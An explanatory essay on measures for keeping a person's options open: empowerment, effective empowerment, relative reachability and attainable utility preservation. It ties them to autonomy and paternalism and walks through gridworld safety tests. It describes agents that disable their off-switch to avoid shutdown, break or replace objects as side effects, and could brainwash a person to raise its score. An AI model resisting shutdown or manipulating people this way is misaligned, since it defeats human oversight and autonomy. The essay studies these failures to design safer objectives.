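# Preserving reachable states versus preserving achievable goals

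## What it means to keep a person's options open

An AI assistant often has to act before it knows what a person wants. One response is to choose actions that leave the person able to do many different things later. Researchers have built several numerical measures of that ability, which fall into two groups. One group counts the future states of the world that the person can bring about. The other measures how many goals the person could achieve, or how well, sometimes giving more weight to the goals that seem most plausible.

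The measures come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Researchers often justify them with ideas from moral philosophy. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested an option-preserving assistant with real users and wrote that its objective "preserves the person's autonomy". That is a strong claim, and whether it holds depends on what the formula for the objective counts.

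### Acting without knowing the goal

Programmers who work with large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, will know what it is like to accept a big block of suggested code and then have to repair the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that such code can be realistic but solve a different problem from the one the programmer had.

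Asking people what they want interrupts them, as Ellis and colleagues note, and assistants are not very good at it. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) traces this weakness to training, where models learn mainly to answer questions, and the questions they do ask tend to be generic and safe and to yield little information. An assistant can fill some gaps alone, for instance by checking a database. But when plausible readings of a request call for different actions, the missing information has to come from the user, according to *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026).

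Users may not tell the machine all of their goals. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) distinguishes the goals people state from the goals they hold, since people leave out whatever they assume the machine already knows. Users may not even have settled preferences to report. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that preferences change over time and are formed partly by the attempt to learn them. People view a medical treatment more favorably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate, so how people are asked what they want can change their answer.

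The other obvious remedy is to infer the goal from behaviour. Researchers often model this as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share an objective that only the person knows. Du and colleagues describe two ways this inference can fail: the person may not act as the assistant's model predicts, or the assistant's list of candidate goals may omit the true one. They demonstrate the problem in a small simulation where a person tries to reach a target square on a grid. Heavy blocks stand in the way, and the assistant can move them but cannot see the target. When the person was walled in at the centre of the grid and the assistant had a correct list of two candidate targets, goal inference succeeded in every trial. When the true target was left off the list, it succeeded in 55% of trials. In the failures, the assistant moved a block onto the target. The person then waited beside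 the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and both stayed stuck.

Du and colleagues also give a simpler example, in which a robot controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that guesses wrong opens B instead. A robot that tries to keep options open would open both B and C. Opening A and D as well would add nothing, because the person does not fit through A, and D leads to the same place as C. On this view, a person's options are the distinct places they can reach.

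*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an assistant that forms no beliefs about what anyone actually wants. It needs only a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal and a model of how the world responds.

### States, goals and rewards

The measures share a few terms, which the four doors can illustrate. A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, as represented in the assistant's model, such as where the person stands and which doors are open. Two situations that the model represents identically are the same state. An *action* is something the person or the assistant can do in a state, such as walking forward or opening door B. Actions lead to new states, and chance sometimes affects which ones. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. The assistant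 and the person each follow a policy, although the assistant may know the person's only roughly.

A *goal* is a condition that a person might want to bring about. Heitzig and Potham represent it as the set of states in which the condition holds. For example, many states satisfy the goal "Be outside the building". A goal is either met or unmet, whereas a *reward function* allows degrees by giving a number to each state, or to each action in a state. It might give 10 to a tidy kitchen and 4 to a half-tidy one. Any goal can be turned into a reward function that gives 1 to the states in the set and 0 to the rest, but turning a reward function into a single goal loses the degrees.

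Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. *Discounting* multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 when it is one step away and about 0.35 when it is ten steps away. The designer picks $\gamma$, and a low value makes distant options count for almost nothing.

*Attainable utility* puts these pieces together. It is the best expected score that an agent can get from here on for a given reward function. For a state $s$ and a reward function $R$,

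$$V^*_R(s)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\ \pi\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the sum of the discounted rewards along one possible future. The expectation averages this sum over chance, and the maximum is the highest such average over all policies $\pi$. Suppose the reward function gives a reward of 1 when the person gets outside and nothing afterwards, with $\gamma$ at 0.9. If the exit is three steps away and each step is certain to succeed, the person's attainable utility is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. It falls to about 0.53 if a locked door forces the person to take a six-step route instead, and to zero if the door blocks the only way out.

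*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) bases a safety method on attainable utility. Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, informally describes the calculation as a search through possible futures that discards one after another until the best plan remains. A person's attainable utility therefore reflects that plan even if the person would never find it. Attainable utility also depends on the agent. In an example from the blog, the sea floods a forest, and the attainable utility of survival goes down for deer and up for fish. The method in *Conservative Agency* measures the assistant's own attainable utility, not the person's.

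States raise the same issue of ownership. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, imagine two agents in separate locked rooms, one of whom has a key. The agent with the key has more possible futures, even if it never leaves. They also note that a state can remain accessible while a person's own actions have less and less influence on whether it occurs, because somebody else controls the outcome. A measure based only on whether the state can occur would not detect this loss of influence.

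Several of the measures use *bits*. One bit is one yes-or-no choice. Two independent choices distinguish four outcomes, and $n$ choices distinguish $2^n$, so the freedom to select any one of $k$ outcomes amounts to $\log_2 k$ bits. Each doubling of the outcomes adds one bit, so going from two outcomes to four adds as much as going from 500 to 1,000. Empowerment, the best-known way of counting states, measures in bits how much a person's actions can determine the states that follow.

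### The two-menu example

The measures differ in the following invented case. An assistant manages a person's affairs and can open one of two menus. Menu A lets the person paint the flat in any of eight colours. Menu B lets the person take a job abroad, care for a parent, or study. Both menus need the same money and the same months, so the assistant cannot open both. The person picks one item from the open menu and is certain to get it, after the same delay in either case.

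The assistant does not know what the person wants. It has four candidate goals:

| Candidate goal | Outcomes that satisfy it | Menu needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repaint the flat in some colour | Any of the eight painted flats | A |
| Take a job abroad | The job abroad | B |
| Care for a parent | Caring for the parent | B |
| Study | Studying | B |

Menu A has eight outcomes and menu B has three. These counts are correct, so an assistant that simply prefers more outcomes will open the paint, but a person deciding for themselves would hardly choose based on the counts alone.

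The assistant can't avoid this problem by being cautious, because opening either menu closes the other, and opening neither leaves the person with nothing from either. TurnTrout uses the term "opportunity cost" for cases where an action makes one goal easier to achieve and another harder. TurnTrout has a theorem that in simple worlds without chance, opportunity cost exists exactly when some state has more than one possible future. So wherever there is a real choice, some option becomes harder to reach, and an assistant that preserves options needs a way to rank the losses.

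Someone has to choose the list of goals. The goal "repaint the flat in some colour" treats the eight colours as interchangeable, which is wrong for a person who could live with green but would hate the other seven. A designer could reasonably have listed eight separate colour goals instead. The physical set-up of the two menus doesn't determine which list is right.

### Autonomy, welfare and paternalism

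Autonomy means self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes an autonomous person as one who lives by their own reasons and motives, free of manipulation. It distinguishes autonomy, which concerns where a person's wants come from, from freedom, which concerns the ability to act and, on some views, includes having the resources to get what one wants. Someone with many options whose desires were planted by a manipulator may therefore be free without being autonomous. This should worry anyone who measures autonomy by counting options, since such a count seems at first to measure freedom.

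The philosopher Joseph Raz treats options as one of three conditions for autonomy. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, summarise the conditions as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. In the two-menu example, having the appropriate mental abilities means that the person can weigh a job abroad against a course of study and act on the result. The range of options is whatever the open menu contains. Independence means that nobody, including the assistant, coerces or manipulates the person's choice. If an assistant opened menu B and then deceived the person into taking the job, it would reduce the person's autonomy even though all three outcomes were still available.

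The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* reports that some theorists count options among the external conditions autonomy requires, while others think autonomy depends only on a person's inner capacities. The philosopher Steven Wall makes a good case for requiring options in *Autonomy and Options*. He imagines people who have the life they want but never had an alternative to it. They may be content, but they have no control over how their lives go. This example supports a need for some options, but it doesn't show that more are always better, and Raz requires only that options be "adequate".

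Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. It can conflict with autonomy, as when a patient refuses life-saving treatment that would be in their interests overall. Many people think the doctor must respect the refusal. A *welfare judgment* is a judgment about what is good for a person, whether or not the person agrees. The doctor can judge that treatment would be good for this patient and still respect the refusal. Welfare and autonomy are also connected, since Wall, among others, treats autonomy as one ingredient of a good life. Raz held that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of good things, a position that *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) finds too strong.

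Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because one believes this will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalism, which overrides people's choice of means when those means would defeat their own ends, from strong paternalism, which overrides the ends. Forcing someone who prefers safety to convenience to wear a seat belt is weak paternalism, while forcing a helmet on a motorcyclist who really does prefer the wind in their hair to safety is strong.

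Suppose the assistant opens menu B because its designer thinks careers and family matter more than paint. The motive fits the definition, and nobody asked the person. Interference is harder to establish. Dworkin describes a father who doubts one child's sense with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, to be spent in the first child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is doubtful that the father interfered with anything. An assistant that fails to open menu A might make the same defence, but it would be less convincing if the savings were the person's own.

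The designer's reasons matter more here than the arithmetic. Two designers might give the three life paths the same extra weight for different reasons, and the assistant would behave identically. One might do it because people in this position more often want those paths, which is a prediction and could turn out false. The other might do it because those paths are better for people, which is a welfare judgment.

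Anyone who builds such an assistant faces the question of whether counting reachable states or measuring achievable goals comes closer to tracking a person's autonomy. If measuring goals does, choosing and weighting them may require the judgments about what is good for the person that keeping options open seemed to make unnecessary.

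## The case for counting reachable states

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in their 2005 paper *Empowerment*, without assistants in mind. They wanted a single score that would fit any agent, from a bacterium to a person, so that nobody would have to write a new scoring rule for each creature and task. More sugar helps a bacterium, higher status helps a chimpanzee, and more money helps a person, in each case by giving the agent more options.

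The simplest score is the number of available actions. This works fairly well in Othello, a board game in which strategy improved sharply once players saw the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them. Elsewhere, two actions often have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues addressed both problems using information theory. They treat an agent's actions as a message sent into the world and measure how much of the message someone could recover from what happens afterwards.

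### How the calculation works

The calculation starts from *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action $A$ and the state $S$ that follows it,

$$I(A;S)=H(S)-H(S\mid A).$$

The first term, $H(S)$, is the entropy of the state: how uncertain the result is, in bits, to someone who does not know the action. The second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does know it. Empowerment is the largest value that this difference can take:

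$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid s).$$

Here the agent starts in state $s$ and takes $n$ actions, after which the world is in state $S_n$. The maximum is over all probability distributions $p$ on the possible action sequences. The designer chooses the time horizon $n$.

In the two-menu example, the assistant can open either menu A, with eight paint colours, or menu B, with three life paths, and the person is certain to get whatever they pick. The choice determines the result, so $H(S\mid A)$ is zero and only $H(S)$ is left. Entropy is highest when all $k$ possible results are equally likely, and it then equals $\log_2 k$. Menu A therefore gives $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits, of empowerment, and menu B gives $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment over this horizon opens menu A.

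A second way to reach the same state doesn't raise the score. If the person can order the green paint by phone or online, there are nine actions but still eight possible painted flats, so the score stays at 3 bits. This depends on what the state records. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or the right hand. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page matters, but different results if the feeling in each hand matters too. If the assistant's model of the world recorded how the person ordered the paint, menu A would rise to $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits, though the person would hardly notice the gain.

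Noise lowers the score. Suppose the painter uses the wrong colour one time in four, and is equally likely to use any of the other seven. Someone who knows what the person ordered would still have about 1.51 bits of uncertainty about the result. Subtracting this from 3 leaves 1.49 bits, slightly less than menu B's score, so the assistant would switch to the life paths purely because the painter is careless.

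The same arithmetic applies to the four-door building that Du and colleagues describe. If the person can always stay where they are, there is one possible result with every door shut, and the score is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. Opening door B gives two possible results and 1 bit, and then opening C gives three and 1.58 bits. Opening A and D as well leaves the score at 1.58 bits, because neither gives the person a new place to go.

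The probabilities in the formula are hypothetical. Menu A reaches 3 bits when each colour has a one-in-eight chance, but this is not a prediction that the person will paint at random. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call this part of the calculation "a device for scoring the state". Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, likewise separate the probabilities that produce the score from how an empowerment-seeking agent behaves. Such an agent works out what it could do from each state and moves to the state with the best score. It may prefer to stand near a cliff because jumping is one more option, even if it never jumps, but it will stand a little further back if its footing is unreliable.

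In the 2005 definition, the message has to reach the agent's own sensors, so control that the agent cannot perceive does not count. Klyubin and colleagues tested this version on a simulated agent that could move around a grid and sense the direction of a signal. An evolutionary algorithm designed the sensor, which could have at most 20 different readings. For an agent starting at the source of the signal, the best sensor gave 4.32 bits over four moves, which is $\log_2 20$, so the agent could bring about any of the 20 readings. For an agent starting 20 squares away in both directions, the best sensor gave only 2.81 bits, equivalent to seven readings, because four moves barely changed the signal.

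Later authors have mostly replaced the sensor with the state of the world, partly because control over a sensor is easy to get. The blogger Jacob Cannell points out in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that standing in front of a mirror gives an agent a great deal of control over what it sees and very little over anything else.

Long horizons take a lot of computation. An agent with five possible moves has almost ten million ten-step sequences, and the number multiplies by five with each further step. When outcomes are noisy, a program has to search for the best probabilities for those sequences instead of just counting results. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) warn in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that this quickly becomes infeasible as the horizon grows. Most working systems therefore use a short horizon or a rough substitute for the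 full calculation.

### Help without a theory of values

The definition allows one agent to compute the score for another agent's actions. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed a robot that acts to raise the empowerment of a nearby human. The first of these laws, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories, forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. Salge and Polani see little hope of programming that rule directly, since even courts argue about what counts as harm. Their robot has a more modest requirement, a model of what the person can do and perceive and of what tends to happen next.

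In one simulation, a laser that cannot hurt the robot blocks a person's way. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. When the robot is far off, its exact position doesn't affect the person's empowerment. So the robot has a reason to block the laser and not to crowd the person, although nobody gave it a rule about either.

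The robot will also try to prevent a person's death without needing a separate penalty for it, because a dead person cannot influence anything and so has zero empowerment. In a related computer game, an empowerment-driven companion moved out of an enemy's line of fire, then rescued the human player, and finally defended itself.

Supporters of empowerment see three advantages in counting reachable states. The first is that the assistant needs no model of human values. It has to know that a person can walk through a doorway, but not whether they would like what is on the other side.

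Second, an assistant with no list of goals cannot have the wrong list. Du and colleagues found that an assistant inferring the person's goal from a faulty list parked a block on top of the target. An empowerment-maximising assistant has a reason to move that block, because the block keeps the person out of a square, and it doesn't need to know that the square is the target.

Counting reachable states keeps an assistant from misreading what the person wants, but the person can still lose the option they want. Suppose the person in the two-menu example wants to study. An assistant that wrongly guesses "paint" opens menu A, and so does one that makes no guess and counts eight reachable states there. The second assistant hasn't misread the person, but the person still can't study. Not guessing a goal is a much weaker safeguard when options compete for the same money and time than in the simulated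 grid, where moving one block rarely rules out anything else.

The third attraction is that the person remains the one who acts. Du and colleagues imagine someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person to the far end, and they want it to clear the path. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) makes a similar point by analogy with a good parent, who helps a child make decisions that matter and does not prescribe the best outcome in advance.

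The formula supports this only in part. If the robot carries the person to a destination of the robot's choosing, the person's actions make no difference and their empowerment is zero. But if it carries them wherever they point, they can reach as many places as they could on foot, so their empowerment is the same. Salge and Polani welcome this second kind of help, since a robot that reliably responds to gestures extends what a person can do. Preserving empowerment protects the person's control over the result, regardless of who does the lifting. That seems right for a person who uses a wheelchair, but perhaps less so for someone learning to walk again.

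That focus on control does address the loss of influence that Yang, Cakmak and colleagues worried about. If a flatmate picks the paint, all eight colours remain possible, but the person's choice no longer affects the result, so the person's empowerment from menu A is zero.

Salge and Polani do not offer the idea as a complete ethics for robots, and they identify the time horizon as a critical limitation. Environmental laws restrict what people may do now to prevent damage later, and a robot with a short horizon would register only the restriction. They also point out that somebody has to choose which of the person's senses to model, and that this choice affects which abilities the robot protects. If the model includes only the person's position, the robot will protect their freedom of movement but not, for instance, their ability to see. A designer who leaves out goals therefore still makes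 a value judgment in deciding which differences in the world are worth recording.

### Different goals, similar means

The claim that the assistant doesn't need to know the goal is much stronger if most goals call for the same help. Cannell argues that they do, as long as the person is planning far enough ahead. Someone who hopes to found a hospital in thirty years and someone who hopes to sail round the world both benefit now from health, money, knowledge and friends. AI researchers call this pattern *instrumental convergence*. They usually describe it as a danger, because an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather power for itself. Cannell sees it as a reason for optimism, arguing that an AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values: "It simply needs to empower us."

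In reply to a sceptical reader he put the argument more formally. Let $V(w_t)$ be the value a person places on the state of the world at time $t$, and let $\beta$ be their discount factor. The assistant doesn't know $V$. Cannell holds that there is a measure of power, $P$, such that

$$f\Big(\sum_{t}\beta^{t}P(w_t)\Big)\approx f\Big(\sum_{t}\beta^{t}V(w_t)\Big)\quad\text{as }\beta\to 1,$$

where $f$ is a planner that returns the best course of action for whatever sum it receives. In words, a patient enough planner would do roughly the same things whether it was pursuing the person's values or their power. He says that this holds for a wide class of values, relying on earlier theorems about convergence. He also adds an argument from change. Human values drift, so any error in a model of them grows over time, whereas power stays useful whatever the values turn into.

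The argument can reverse the ranking of the two menus. The scores of 3 and 1.58 bits count only the first choice. If the horizon is longer, and each life path leads to six further possibilities while a painted wall leads to none, Menu B has 18 distinct results and scores 4.17 bits. The assistant then opens it without any opinion about whether careers matter more than walls. People tend to consider a choice important when a lot follows from it, which supports counting states over long periods.

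Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Cannell's essay that people ultimately want to have fun and not to suffer, rather than to have power. Evolution may have given people a taste for fun because playful animals became more capable, but it doesn't follow that a person at play is seeking capability. An AI devoted to someone's empowerment would therefore want different things for them than they want for themselves. Byrnes expects it would want them to accumulate resources and never spend them, and to *want* to live that way.

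Byrnes illustrates the worry with two things an AI might do on a Monday. It could gather resources and hand them to the person on Tuesday, or it could brainwash the person into wanting more power, so that they gather more resources themselves from Tuesday onwards. Both leave the person with more influence over the future, and Byrnes could not see how the formula would distinguish between them.

Cannell conceded that taking the long view favours saving over spending and that his approach sacrifices some short-term satisfaction. He suggested that an AI could use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, which is why his essay's title includes "almost". On brainwashing, he answered that an AI more capable than humans would find it more effective to produce the wealth itself than to remake the person into someone who could.

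The answer about brainwashing is weak because it relies on brainwashing being inefficient. If brainwashing ever became the more efficient method, nothing in the objective would rule it out, and on most accounts of autonomy it is about the worst thing an assistant could do. The suggestion about the short term is more reasonable, but an assistant that learns what people value in the short term again needs a model of their values, and it also needs a date when the short term ends. Another commenter noted that this date is hard to set, because the AI is short-sighted if the date is too early and never lets anyone spend their money if it is too late.

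In the same discussion, a reader raised the harder case of someone who, after five hundred years of a full life, decided to stop living. Cannell replied that an AI working only for that person's empowerment would never want them to give up, and he considers this the correct result. By the same reasoning, an assistant should oppose a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment, since no other choice removes as many options. In both cases, maximising the person's options conflicts with respecting their decision.

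### Counting the influence people actually use

Standard empowerment also counts outcomes that people could never bring about in practice. Cannell observes that some sequence of keystrokes, sent to the internet right now, would give any of his readers control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Nobody can work out what that sequence is, but the maximum in the formula covers every sequence, so the money counts as within each reader's reach.

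*Effective empowerment* drops the maximum and measures the same mutual information under the person's actual behaviour. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. If the robot maximises standard empowerment, which the paper calls potential empowerment, it climbs to the top and stays there, because every route down is open from the summit. If it maximises effective empowerment, it learns to go down by many different routes. Potential empowerment at any point is the highest effective empowerment that any behaviour could achieve from there. The person in Byrnes's objection, who saves and never spends, is like the robot that maximises potential empowerment.

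Myers and colleagues built an assistant on the effective version. They look at the person's current action $a^{H}_t$ and at a future state $s^{+}$, which they pick by looking a random number of steps ahead, with the discount factor $\gamma$ setting how far ahead they tend to look. The objective adds up the mutual information between the two over time:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,I(a^{H}_t;\,s^{+}\mid s_t)\right].$$

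Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies that the human and the robot actually follow. The sum gives the robot a reason both to make the human's actions matter now and to help the human reach states where their actions will matter later.

The change was partly practical, because an assistant can watch what people do but has no record of what they would do if they behaved in the most influential way possible. Myers and colleagues also wanted the assistant to help people toward their own goals. They object that the earlier method of Du and colleagues doesn't necessarily let users reach the goals they want, and say that their own method empowers people to reach "the desired states, not all states". They prove that, under certain assumptions, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on how well people do on average at whatever they are pursuing.

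The person's aims affect the measure through their habits. Suppose nine in ten people offered the paint menu chose white, and the rest split evenly among the other seven colours. The choice then carries only 0.75 bits, although the shop still stocks all eight. Suppose half of those offered the life paths went abroad, a quarter cared for a parent and a quarter studied. This choice carries 1.5 bits, so the assistant opens menu B. It has used evidence about what people in this position do when they have the chance, without a list of goals or an explicit guess about what anyone wants.

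This makes effective empowerment a less pure case of counting states, and probably a better guide to what is useful. But mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about the action, so if the assistant has only ever recorded this person choosing to study, menu B is worth zero bits, even though the person knows exactly what they want and gets it every time. The problem is smaller when the assistant learns from many people who have settled on different paths, because their choices vary. The score then describes the group, and a person with unusual aims gets whatever help suits the others.

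The change also does not fully answer Byrnes. Myers and colleagues warn that their objective can still conflict with a person's goal when pursuing that goal closes off others. A couple with a child have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, so an assistant that counted those choices might discourage them from having a child. Learning from present behaviour also risks overlooking options that people are not pursuing. Someone who has never considered working abroad, or who gave up on the idea after years of refusals, will not be acting on it. An assistant that relies on their present behaviour would have little reason to keep that option open, even though they might take it if they learned that they could.

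## The case for preserving the ability to pursue many objectives

Empowerment measures how many states a person can bring about, whatever those states are. If the assistant in the two-menu example replaced the eight paint colours with eight curtain patterns, the person's empowerment would stay at 3 bits, even though every colour was gone. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives this kind of substitution as a reason not to use empowerment to limit the damage an AI does. Its alternative, *relative reachability*, checks each state separately, so access to a new state can't make up for the loss of an old one.

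A robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase in its path because its reward function doesn't cover vases, and nobody can list everything it shouldn't break. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a general penalty for disruption from the robot's reward. Some tasks require damage, so the designer has to set the size of the penalty carefully. It should be small enough that the robot will still break eggs to make an omelette, but large enough that it won't break a vase to save a few seconds.

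### Keeping states within reach

The reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ is

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. Reachability is 1 for the state the robot is already in and 0 for a state it can never reach. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

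$$\text{Loss}(x,b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\max\{0,\;R(b;y)-R(x;y)\}.$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $b$ is a baseline state to compare it with, and $y$ runs over all $n$ states. Taking the maximum with zero means only losses count.

If a model of a room with two vases records only whether each vase is intact or broken, it has four states. While both vases are intact, the robot can reach all four, because it can break either or both. Breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, so the penalty without discounting is 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach, and the penalty rises to 0.75. Earlier methods based the penalty only on whether the robot could return to the baseline state, so they gave the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred.

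Krakovna and colleagues showed why this matters in a gridworld, a simple simulation in which an agent moves around a grid. A box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. The agent can't exactly undo either push, because it ends up on the other side of the box. An agent with the older penalty therefore had no reason to avoid the corner and took the shorter route. An agent with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route, because a box in the corner puts many more states out of reach.

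The choice of baseline also matters, because a method meant to preserve options can lead an agent to stop someone from using one. In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents that compared the world with its starting state took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a hungry customer couldn't eat it. They did this because eating the dish was irreversible and would have incurred a penalty.

Comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted causes a different problem. An agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt did so, collected the reward, and then put the vase back to break, because it would have broken without the agent. The *stepwise inaction* baseline avoided both mistakes. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and projects both possibilities forward to catch delayed effects. But if an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing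 at almost any moment would cause a crash that spills any coffee in the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it.

The formula gives every state the same importance. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value being able to reach some states much more than others, and suggest adding a weight for each state, perhaps learned from human feedback.

### Why Turner starts from what people want

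Turner thinks an event is a big deal to someone if it changes how well they can get what they want, so he considers it a mistake to start from states at all. Scrambling stars that nobody could ever reach would change the state of the universe enormously but wouldn't matter to anyone. Losing your keys or getting locked in a room can matter a lot, even though very little changes physically.

He also asks the reader to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus, first with no idea what anything is made of and then in their usual state of mind. He predicts that the bonus would feel equally important both times. If people judged importance by how much the world changes, their judgments should depend on how they divide the world into things, but those judgments don't seem to.

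The obvious reply is to weight each state by how much people care about it. Turner answers that this is his own view "with extra steps". The weights contain all the information about what people want, and the states are a way of recording it.

People judge their prospects by what they believe, which complicates this view, as Turner acknowledged after a reader raised the problem. Someone about to drive off a cliff may think their prospects are excellent, and an AI that protected this belief would have a reason to keep them distracted. The AI should protect what they can actually attain, which is harder to measure.

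### How attainable utility preservation works

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses the same quantity, but for the AI itself. Turner and colleagues point out that designers often get the reward function wrong and correct it later, which is too late if a factory robot has already broken an expensive machine. They want the robot to stay able to do the right task once somebody specifies it. Since nobody has specified it yet, the designer supplies *auxiliary reward functions* as stand-ins and penalizes the robot for changing its ability to pursue them.

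Let $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ be the robot's attainable utility for auxiliary reward function $R_i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the best plan for $R_i$. Let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The penalty adds up the absolute changes:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i}\left|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

The robot then maximises its main reward minus a scaled version of the penalty:

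$$\text{adjusted reward}=\text{main reward}-\lambda\times\frac{\text{penalty}}{\text{scale}}.$$

The scale is the robot's total attainable utility if it does nothing, $\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, and the designer chooses the weight $\lambda$.

Suppose there are three auxiliary reward functions, with these attainable utilities:

| Auxiliary reward function | If the robot does nothing | If the robot acts | Absolute change |
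|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 17 | 5 |

The penalty is 5 and the scale is 20. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the deduction is 0.67 × 5/20, or about 0.17, so an action that earns 1 for the main task has a total reward of 0.83. Doubling all the auxiliary rewards would double both the penalty and the scale, leaving the deduction unchanged. The weight $\lambda$ roughly reflects how much the designer distrusts the main reward function.

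A penalty on decreases alone would be 4 in this case. The full penalty also counts increases, where the robot gets better at something, to discourage it from escaping shutdown. A robot that is off can't pursue any reward function, so escaping shutdown raises its auxiliary values. If only decreases counted, the robot could hide from its designers without penalty. But counting increases also discourages useful changes, as Krakovna and colleagues note. A robot that built a ramp for a wheelchair user would be penalized if the ramp also let the robot reach more places.

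Relative reachability is a special case of attainable utility preservation (AUP). Here, the robot has one auxiliary reward function for each state, which gives a reward of 1 when the robot first reaches that state and 0 otherwise. The attainable utility for each function is then the reachability of its state, and averaging the decreases gives relative reachability. AUP allows any other list of reward functions, so it can include objectives that many different states satisfy.

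AUP's result can depend on how the designer lists the auxiliary reward functions. In the two-menu example, suppose that the assistant could place any of the orders itself and that both menus stay available if it waits a day. Let the four candidate goals be the auxiliary reward functions, each worth 1 if attainable, and ignore discounting. Opening menu A rules out three of the four, so the penalty divided by the scale is 3/4. Opening menu B rules out only repainting, which gives 1/4, so AUP favours the life paths. If the designer instead lists the eight colours separately, there are eleven reward functions, and AUP favours the paint because the figures become 3/11 for menu A and 8/11 for menu B.

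### What the experiments found

In 2019 Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each designed to check for one mistake: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet that was on its way to someone. An ordinary agent made the first three mistakes, while an AUP agent that planned with a perfect model of the world made none.

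The agent with relative reachability disabled the off-switch and put the vase back, but this is weak evidence against counting states. Turner and colleagues attributed both failures to the method's baseline and its lack of a penalty for increases in reachability. They expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalized increases as AUP does.

More surprisingly, five auxiliary reward functions were enough to discourage side effects, even though they assigned random numbers to states and nothing in them indicated that crates or people mattered. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue different objectives tend to rise and fall together. If these abilities were unrelated, a designer would have to generate a huge number of random functions before finding one that happened to discourage side effects.

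A version of AUP that learned by trial and error, without a model of the world, failed the paper's off-switch test, Correction. In this test, the agent is shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward function gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. If the agent disables the switch at once, its attainable utility is 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. If it does nothing for one step, its attainable utility is still 249, because it can disable the switch on the second step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. The planning agent avoided this error because it compared disabling the switch with doing nothing for several steps, long enough for the shutdown to happen.

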